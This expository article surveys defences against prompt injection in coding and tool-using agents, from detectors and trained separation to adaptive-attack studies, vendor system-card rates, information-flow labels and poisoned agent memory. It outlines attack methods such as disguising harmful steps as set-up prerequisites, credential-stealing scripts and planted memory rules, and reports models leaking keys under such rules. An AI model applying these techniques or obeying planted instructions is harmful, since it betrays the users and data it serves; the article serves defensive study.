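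A **detector** is a second model, often much smaller than the main one, that reads the text first and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers typically train it on harmless prompts and known attacks. This approach therefore relies on hostile text looking different from harmless text, and on future attacks resembling past ones.

Some detectors use a hidden test instead. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably changed the model's goal. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text. These tests assume that the attacker can't write text that affects the model differently during the test.

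StruQ and SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions planted in data. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels, divided by reserved markers that the harness removes from incoming data. It then trains the model on examples in which the data channel contains an instruction and the right response ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Both methods still feed the two channels into the same model, and both depend on the model generalising from the attacks in its training to ones it has never seen.

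**Instruction hierarchies.** The model's developer trains it to rank its sources, typically with the operator's standing instructions first, the user next and tool results last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. This depends on the harness ranking every piece of text correctly, which it fails to do when a developer pastes in a stranger's text, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* includes pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that developers may need to manage. A hierarchy also helps only if the planted instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and "run the set-up script" doesn't obviously conflict with "fix the failing test".

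### What happens when attackers adapt?

Developers usually test these defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, but an actual attacker can study a defence and rewrite the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them. Ten deal at least partly with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

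Each adaptive attack repeated a loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Try them on the defended system and score how close each one came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use the scores to update the method that proposes the next batch.

The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, but the researchers found this method unreliable. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose better attacks. The third was a genetic search, in which a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers used the method they expected to work best.

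| Defence against prompt injection | Type | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Trained separation | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained separation | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% success against each |
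| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but they did not stop new attacks written for them. Meta SecAlign had reported a rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran fixed attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, they also saw rates as low as 1%, so their set-up wasn't unusually easy to attack.

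The attacks on StruQ often imitated messages from the system's operator. Others presented a harmful step as a prerequisite for the user's request. Repeating the request does little against this second kind, because the agent already treats the step as part of that request. Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful and no attempt to override the user. A detector could catch them only by also flagging much more legitimate text.

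On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one differently. They also gave the attackers as much computing power as they needed, and sometimes access to a detector's confidence score. An opportunist who plants one instruction has neither, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such people. But an attacker can download an open detector or subscribe to a commercial coding agent, and practise on it privately. We therefore can't infer much from the results about how often attacks happen, but they are a good reason to doubt a near-zero success rate measured only against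 old attacks.

None of these tests involved a coding agent. The main benchmark for agents, AgentDojo, simulates office work such as messaging and scheduling. The 12 defences also didn't include an instruction hierarchy. The most recent evidence on coding agents and newer models comes from the vendors.

### What do the 2026 system cards report?

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. The tests of its behaviour as an agent used Claude Code and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. Anthropic also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

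For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic published results on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
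| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between the two companies may have changed.

A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, but the measured rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the rate implied by independence was 7.2% and the measured rate was 5.5%. These gaps suggest that successes cluster in the more vulnerable scenarios, though making 15 attempts still raised the rate for Opus 5 tenfold.

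The Gray Swan benchmark isn't specific to coding, and attack success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and inexpensive model. It largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces.

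Anthropic also reports a coding-specific test against adaptive attackers, with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June system card, gives attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The meaning of these rates depends heavily on whether they count attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of independent attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 200 is about 56%. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model resisted every attempt in almost all scenarios. Opus 4.8 also has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, which may be because Anthropic made the test harder in the meantime. Figures from different system cards therefore don't form a reliable trend.

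These results are much better than those in Nasr and colleagues' study. Newer models do seem to resist planted instructions far more often, and the commissioned test by Trajectory Labs also suggests this. But the studies measure different things. Nasr and colleagues kept improving an attack to find out whether a defence could fail. A system card counts successful attacks within a fixed number of attempts, using attackers that the vendor built or hired, and that count could rise with a cleverer attacker or a larger budget.

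Where the text appears could matter just as much, as it did when Fu and colleagues moved the same hostile text from a document to a live error message. A low average in a "coding environment" is more informative if the card also breaks it down by route, so that a team can see whether the test included error messages, issues and instruction files.

### Does the comparison with SQL injection still help?

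David C's argument against the comparison applies equally to detectors, marking and trained priorities, since all three are attempts to add a distinction the model lacks. He concludes that some systems may be unsuitable for language models. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

One possible reply, based on the 2026 results, is that a problem can become rare without disappearing. Few people would refuse to use a coding agent on a hobby project because one attack in 500 succeeds. This reply is much weaker for a company whose agent can reach customer data, since the attacker chooses when to try and can practise first. David C recommends that organisations log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may give them away. The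 logs would not reveal attackers who practise on a private copy of the same product instead of the company's own agent.

Since the model can't separate instructions from data, it is better to enforce the separation in the harness. The harness can fix in advance which actions the model can take, much as a parameterised query fixes the structure of a database operation. If the only available tool runs an existing test by name, no wording in an issue or a README can make the agent send an email. Even if the text completely confuses the model, the attacker can only influence which test runs.

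This reply is compatible with most of what David C recommends. He wants designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, instead of trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He also points out that SQL injection declined only after a decade of breaches, when better defaults became common. The disagreement is about how much useful work an agent can still do under such limits. The Record notes that one proposal he highlights would, as its author admits, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Narrow tools suit an agent that sorts support tickets, but a coding agent has to write and run new programs, and nobody can list those operations in advance.

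### A README that says to run a script

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in each of two projects with identical READMEs, which say, "Before running the tests, run the set-up script." In one project, the script creates a database that the test needs in order to pass, while in the other it searches the machine for credentials.

If an ordinary project and an attack have the same README text, a check that uses only that text can't distinguish them, even with better training or a larger detector. Blocking the instruction prevents the agent from setting up the ordinary project, and allowing it lets the attack succeed.

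The structural checks don't help much either. The script is inside the project, so its path is valid. The command is well formed and may be on the allowlist. If the project is pinned to a commit, the script hasn't changed since that commit, but that doesn't mean anyone reviewed it.

Marking the README as untrusted doesn't determine which of its instructions the agent should follow, since the developer wants the agent to use it. An instruction hierarchy has the same problem. The README ranks below the developer's request, but running a set-up script appears to serve that request.

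The useful information is who could have written the sentence and the script, and whether the developer chose to rely on that person for this purpose.

| Where the README and script came from | What the developer asked for | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own repository, after a colleague's review | Fix a failing test | Run the script in the usual sandbox |
| A library the developer chose, at a reviewed and verified version | Install the library | Run it in a sandbox without credentials |
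| The same library, after an update that nobody has reviewed | Install the library | Show the developer what changed first |
| An unfamiliar package that the agent opened while tracing an error | Fix a failing test | Use the README as information, and ask before running anything |
| A stranger's pull request | Review the proposed change | Don't run the script outside a disposable environment |

The wording is the same in every row, but the right response depends on who wrote the text and what the developer asked for. A library's maintainer is a reasonable authority on how to install the library, but not on whether the agent should change the developer's login keys.

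Besides checking who wrote a script, the agent can read it. This is worth doing because it would expose a crude attack and give the agent a reason to refuse. But a script that looks harmless may still be unsafe to run with the developer's full permissions. It can download more code when it runs, and whoever controls the download can change it after the agent has looked. A long script may also hide its purpose from a reviewer, whether human or model.

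Checking an input's wording still helps somewhat. If a README asks the agent to upload private keys, the agent should refuse regardless of who wrote it. A detector can catch such requests, and a model with good judgement will refuse many subtler ones. READMEs are still hard to validate because an attacker can use an ordinary sentence that doesn't look suspicious.

Provenance can also mislead, because an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account inherits the trust that developers placed in the maintainer, as the hijacked skills in AIR's research show. Verification can establish which repository and version the code came from, but not that an honest person controlled the repository. The script should therefore run in a sandbox without credentials even when its origin looks trustworthy.

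The harness also has to record provenance itself. It can identify which file or tool a piece of text came from when it adds the text to the context, but the model may then combine that text with other material and propose a command that doesn't mention its source. To base a decision about that command on provenance, the harness needs labels that stay with the data as the agent works.

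## Can tracking where data came from give both security and autonomy?

Information-flow control gives the harness the kind of record needed in the README example. The harness labels each piece of data by its origin and by who may read it, carries the labels through the agent's work, and checks them before each tool call. Ordinary code does this, so text that persuades the model can't change a label. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics for conventional programs in 1976. The method is harder to use with language models because they mix together everything they read.

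### How do the labels work?

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of its sources, a rule that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write with the symbol ⊔:

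label of result = label of source 1 ⊔ label of source 2

For integrity, combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result (trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted). For confidentiality, only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's context led to a particular output, so the harness normally gives each output the combined label of the whole context. After the agent reads one untrusted web page, everything it produces counts as untrusted, even if the model ignored the page.

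Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper mainly from Microsoft, use two policies:

- **Trusted action:** the call may go ahead if the agent chose it while its context was trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

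Actions with serious consequences must satisfy the trusted-action policy. Calls that send data out need to satisfy only that policy or the permitted-flow policy. In a trusted context, no untrusted text can have prompted the call, so the harness treats the disclosure as intended by the user. In an untrusted context, an attacker may have prompted the call, but the permitted-flow policy ensures that the data goes only to people who could already read it.

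Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies these ideas to the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Reading the stranger's issue makes the agent's context untrusted, and reading the private repository makes it private. The agent then can't post to the public repository. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private ones, can still finish its work without approval. Labels also let an agent fix an application and its library together if both repositories are private, which Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session would prevent.

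The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the planning model and the tools, so their threat model excludes poisoned tool descriptions and hostile text that the user pastes in. Labels don't stop the model from misunderstanding a request. Costa and colleagues note that their system tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent posts a public comment only when a private test fails, anyone who sees the comment learns that the test failed, even though the comment contains no private text.

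### What may the planning model see?

If reading a single web page makes an agent's whole context untrusted, the agent can do little afterward. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. To summarise an email, for example:

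1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model may see an answer, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories, only if the controller can verify it. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

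It also has a security flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to that address, even though the planted instruction never reaches it.

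Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses this by tracking where values came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables came from which others. Since it has recorded that the address came from the notes, it can require the user's approval before sending anything to an unfamiliar recipient. However, someone has to write and maintain the rules for each tool, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's own features, such as types that can change while a program runs, make strong guarantees hard to prove.

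FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. It hides a tool result only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planning model reads trusted results directly. The planning model can also open a variable and read the untrusted text, but its context then becomes untrusted too. Instead, it can ask the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to contain a planted instruction, so a policy can allow important actions after the planning model has seen it.

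| Design | What the planning model may see |
|---|---|
| Dual LLM | The user's request, variable names, and answers from a fixed list |
| CaMeL | The user's request, from which it writes the plan |
| FIDES | Trusted results, variable names and answers of a fixed type, or the full untrusted text if it gives up its trusted context |

The difference matters for what Costa and colleagues call data-dependent tasks, in which the tool calls needed depend on what the data contains. One example is "Do what the email asks", which a planner can't complete without seeing at least part of the email. "Send my last three emails to Bob" isn't data-dependent, because it needs the same tool calls whatever the emails contain.

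Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. After they discounted a few cases that the benchmark had misjudged, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against any agent with policy checks. This result is partly built into the test, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark uses for an attack. In real use, somebody has to label the data without knowing where the attacks will be.

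The checks alone were enough to stop the attacks. Hiding untrusted text mainly helped recover some of the work that the checks blocked.

| Tasks completed, no attack present | Unprotected agent | Simple agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

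FIDES did worse than the simple agent on travel tasks because the policy allowed many of the necessary tools even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often struggled to work with variables.

### How many approvals does it save?

Earlier system-level defences, including FIDES and CaMeL, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this figure comes from an uneven comparison. The protected agents had to finish without human help, and a blocked action counted as a failure, while the unprotected agents could take any action, including many that a real product would have asked a human about first.

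They propose two measures that count the human's work. Let v be the number of times a run needs human approval because an action doesn't satisfy the policy, and let n be the number of tasks. ("HITL" stands for human in the loop, and "TCR" for task completion rate.)

- **HITL load** = the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes
- **TCR@k** = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ n

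TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as many approvals as it needs. An unprotected agent has no labels to consult, so every consequential action needs approval.

With o3-mini, FIDES completed about twice as many tasks as the unprotected agent when neither could ask for help (a TCR@0 of 50.1% versus 24.3%). The unprotected agent's TCR@∞ was 62.5%, which is 12.4 percentage points higher than FIDES's TCR@0, but that comparison allows only the unprotected agent to ask for help.

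This correction is fair for a developer who would otherwise approve each action by hand. It is less relevant to someone who uses Claude Code's auto mode or turns approvals off, because they already let the agent work unattended and accept the risk that a classifier or the model will miss an attack. They would get stronger protection in exchange for a lower completion rate.

#### Endorsing data instead of approving actions

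Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't give the planning model the policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to act. PRUDENTIA gives the model each tool's policy and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model has to give a reason and list the tool calls it plans to make next.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email labelled untrusted contains ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential tool call:

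| What the agent does | Approvals (v) | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the email without endorsement | 10, one for each action | Adds 10 to HITL load, and counts as completed only from TCR@10 |
| Asks the user to endorse the email | 1 | Adds 1 to HITL load, and counts as completed from TCR@1 |

If the agent only needs to show the email to the user, it can read the email without endorsement and without asking the user for anything, because no consequential action follows.

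Endorsement reduces the number of decisions but makes each one more important. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the email, the user would see a separate request for it when approving actions one at a time, but not after endorsing the email. Endorsement is worthwhile only if people read one email more carefully than they read ten prompts, which seems plausible for a short message but not for a long log file.

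#### The results

Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo five times with each agent. "Labels only" is a simple agent with policy checks that doesn't hide any text.

| Model | Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Unprotected | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |
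| o4-mini | Unprotected | 48.6 | 32.8% | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | Labels only | 34.6 | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 19.2 | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Unprotected | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | Labels only | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Labels alone reduced the HITL load by a factor of up to 1.5, and the agent completed just as many tasks. The paper's main claims, which cover only o3-mini and o4-mini, are that PRUDENTIA had a HITL load up to 1.9 times lower than that of FIDES and a TCR@0 up to 9 percentage points higher. With GPT-5, the HITL load was more than five times lower and the TCR@0 was almost 16 points higher. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, PRUDENTIA with GPT-5 needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed, compared with about three for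 every four tasks without protection.

With GPT-4o, the result was the reverse. FIDES had a HITL load of 7.8, compared with 23.8 for PRUDENTIA, and completed more tasks without human help. Planning around a policy seems to require a model that reasons well, so the method may work better as models improve.

The FIDES figure also shows a weakness of HITL load. The measure counts approvals only in completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, while the unprotected agent completed 72.2%. A low HITL load is therefore a good result only if the completion rate is also high.

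PRUDENTIA also uses more text. With GPT-4o, it cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents per task, about four to ten times as much as the agent with labels only. Kolluri and colleagues say they haven't tried to reduce this.

PRUDENTIA stopped every attack on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, without asking for a single approval. Some of the planted text was in issues on a code-hosting site, but the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which didn't require reading the issue. When a developer asks an agent to fix the bug in an issue, the agent has to read it.

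### What happens in a repository?

In AgentDojo, between 5% and 44% of the tasks in each group are data-dependent. In programming nearly every task is, because the agent chooses its next step from what it has just read. Applying the two policies strictly to the failing test shows how soon this becomes a problem. Assume that the project is private and uses an outside package:

| Step | Label of the context when the agent chooses the step | Verdict |
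|---|---|---|
| Read the team's source code | Trusted, team only | Allowed |
| Run the test | Trusted, team only | Allowed, but the output includes an error message from the outside package |
| Search the web for the error | Untrusted, team only | Needs approval, because the search service isn't on the team |
| Edit the source code | Untrusted, team only | Needs approval |
| Rerun the test | Untrusted, team only | Needs approval |

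After the first error message, the agent goes back to asking about almost every step. Labels also persist after the session ends. If the agent edits a file while its context is untrusted, the file becomes untrusted, and so does the context of the next agent that reads it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels are no longer useful for making decisions.

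Endorsement helps less in debugging than with the to-do list. There, one email led to ten actions, so one endorsement replaced ten approvals. In debugging, each action produces new output for the developer to endorse, so ten test runs could need ten endorsements.

A quarantined model limited to answers of a fixed type could read the error message and return a line number, a file from the project's own list, and one of twenty kinds of error. That would often be enough to find the right place in the code, but fixing the code may require the message itself or an example from the package's documentation.

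*Twin Agent* (2026) provides some evidence of this difficulty. It tests a coding agent with separated privileges on part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes. One half of the system, the Safe Agent, receives a limited amount of hint text, which its instructions describe as untrusted. In a comparison on four bugs, the agent found none of them without the hints. A written reminder and a detector protect the Safe Agent, so part of the defence is again probabilistic.

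### Secure design patterns

If a general-purpose agent can't have strong security guarantees, a developer can build a narrower agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Each pattern could suit some software development task, though often a small one.

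| Pattern | How it works | A job it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | Starting one of several approved build jobs |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Collecting this week's issues and posting a summary to the team |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one item and return a restricted answer, which another step combines | Sorting 200 bug reports by type |
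| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text for a model that has them | Finding a version number in release notes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that processes the untrusted data | Listing the licence of every package |
| Context-minimisation | The harness removes text from the context once it has served its purpose | Turning a user's question into a database search, then answering from the results alone |

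These patterns protect the choice of actions better than the content of those actions. For example, an issue can't make the second agent in the table send an email, but it can still distort the summary.

One of the paper's ten case studies is a software engineering agent that reads documentation, installs packages and submits code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs:

1. The agent asks the user before sensitive actions. This interrupts the work that users wanted to automate, and an attacker can avoid the prompt. Instead of installing a malicious package, the agent can add a line of code that needs it and wait for the developer to install it when the build fails.
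2. The agent uses only trusted documentation and code when it takes sensitive actions. This is safer, provided that someone has chosen the sources and tools well, but the agent becomes much less useful.
3. A quarantined model turns outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names of no more than 30 characters, for example. A planted instruction is unlikely to survive this. The agent, however, loses every explanation and example written in plain language.

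The third is the safest of the three, and dual LLM is the only one of the six patterns that the authors apply to this case. It might work well for a stable, well-designed library with clear function names. It would work badly when developers most want help, which is when they are trying to find out why an unfamiliar package doesn't behave as its function names suggest. The format also restricts only what the model reads, so the package's code still needs a sandbox if the agent runs it.

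### Labels in real coding tools

Researchers and vendors have since started to apply labels to coding agents. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add experimental support for labels to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The command-line tool combines these into one label for its context and checks calls to some of the server's tools. Microsoft says the checks don't yet cover the server's remaining tools or other MCP servers.

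Such broad labels are easy to assign but often wrong. If a private repository contains a copied outside package with a planted instruction, the server would label that instruction trusted. It would also label a maintainer's own carefully reviewed code untrusted because the code is public. The labels work much better for the GitHub leak, where the important boundary is between public and private, than for the failing test.

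GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on repositories automatically, makes finer distinctions. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels based on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has accepted it:

- merged: changes that are part of the project's main branch;
- approved: items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories;
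- unapproved: items from outside contributors, including first-time ones;
- none: items from anonymous users and first-time users with no history;
- blocked: items from users whom the maintainers have banned.

The maintainer sets a minimum level for each agent, and software outside the model removes everything below that level before the model reads anything. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that reviews or restructures code, and "unapproved" for one that sorts issues, since it has to read what the public writes. GitHub advises against letting an agent that sees everything, such as a spam detector, make direct changes.

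Maintainers can raise an item's level with a label or a thumbs-up, and lower it with a thumbs-down. Endorsing an item this way takes almost no effort, because maintainers already react to comments like this. It also happens before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't have to stop and wait.

The filter trusts a maintainer's account even if an attacker has taken it over. It tracks private data but doesn't yet stop that data from leaking to another repository. It also covers only what the agent fetches from GitHub, not error messages from running tests.

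*ActPlane* (2026) covers that route by tracking labels in the operating system, beneath the harness. Every process, file and network address can carry labels, which spread whenever a program starts another program, reads or writes a file, or opens a connection. An agent can't lose a label by running a script that the harness can't interpret. But labels are permanent by default, so they spread quickly. A package installer that reads from the internet passes its label to every file it writes, and those files pass it to every test that loads them.

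### Can finer labels stop the spread?

One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares one label for a whole session with a separate label for each item in an agent's memory. A single label covers every influence but makes the method impractical for interactive work. Separate labels are much more usable, but the system has to identify which sources support each item. An attacker can write text that obscures this connection, and the item may then get a label that is too permissive. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and relies on operating-system limits as a second line of defence.

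Costa and colleagues mention a related method that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. If the untrusted messages made no difference, the new answer doesn't inherit their label. This could help when an agent has read an irrelevant web page, but not when it needs the information in an untrusted error message.

Another approach is to have a separate agent read the untrusted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent has its own label and can still use tools after it reads untrusted data, as long as the policy allows the particular call, whereas the quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern can't use any tools. A coding agent could therefore send a subagent to investigate a package and keep its own context trusted. The subagent's report is also untrusted, though, so the main agent can safely read only a restricted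 version of it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output carries from each source, so that a trace of untrusted text counts less than a page of it. The amount is an imperfect guide to the danger, because one word can replace a safe package with a malicious one. The paper also suggests using verified origins, which seems more promising for programming. Signed documentation or a change from an authenticated maintainer could justify a less restrictive label. Much of the evidence already exists, because software projects record who wrote and approved each change.

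Someone still has to decide when it is safe to relax a label. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), current work lacks principled rules for doing so, as well as methods that slow the agent down less.

### Where should the checks be?

The failing test needed so many approvals because the policy treated each edit and test run as consequential. If the agent works in a disposable sandbox without credentials, a team could let it take these steps in an untrusted context and check labels only when something leaves the sandbox:

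| Action that leaves the sandbox | Policy | Result after the agent has read private code and an outside error message |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for the error | Permitted flow | Needs approval, because the search could contain private code |
| Save the fix to a separate branch of the private repository | Permitted flow | Allowed, because the same people can read both |
| Merge the fix into the main branch, or deploy it | Trusted action | Needs approval |

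Edits and test runs no longer need approval, and the labels add information the sandbox lacks about where data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* similarly argues that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still leak secrets in a plausible message, whereas a check on the data's origin can stop it.

This arrangement protects secrets better than it protects code. The agent wrote the fix in an untrusted context, so the fix is untrusted until a developer reviews and merges it. Merging endorses every line of the change at once. If the reviewer misses a backdoor or a planted instruction, it becomes trusted along with the rest of the file, and the next agent that reads the file may act on it without asking anyone.

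## What remains unsolved in securing tool-using language models?

Most of the defences described so far judge one action by one agent in one session, and assume that the threat comes from an outside attacker. Many of the unsolved problems arise when one of those assumptions fails.

### Poisoned memory

A planted instruction can remain after the session ends if it gets into the agent's notes or a project's instruction files. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares such an instruction to a malicious comment that a website stores and serves to every later visitor.

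Studies disagree about how easily untrusted text gets into a coding agent's memory. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult in some early attempts on Claude Code and Codex, using the vendors' own models. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, succeeded in 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code, but they ran it with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The planted texts and the tasks also differed, so the models may not explain the whole gap.

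Even the vendors' own models often follow a bad rule once it is in a trusted file. Gadgil and colleagues planted three rules in a made-up workspace and ran each test ten times.

| Model | Exposed a login key | Installed a package version with known flaws | Recommended a particular credit card | Rule still in memory after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
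| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from separate runs and averages the three rules. With ten trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

A model that refuses to follow a bad rule may still leave it in place. Claude Opus 4.7 warned the user about the credit-card rule but usually didn't delete it, so a weaker model could still follow it in a later session. GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it didn't recognise the danger. It moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, which every session loads, and told the user to install the package.

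Deleting a bad rule may not be enough either. When Haiku worked on a second coding task, it exposed the key in every trial, up from 60% of trials in the first. The code from the first task was already in the project, and Gadgil and colleagues think this made Haiku less suspicious.

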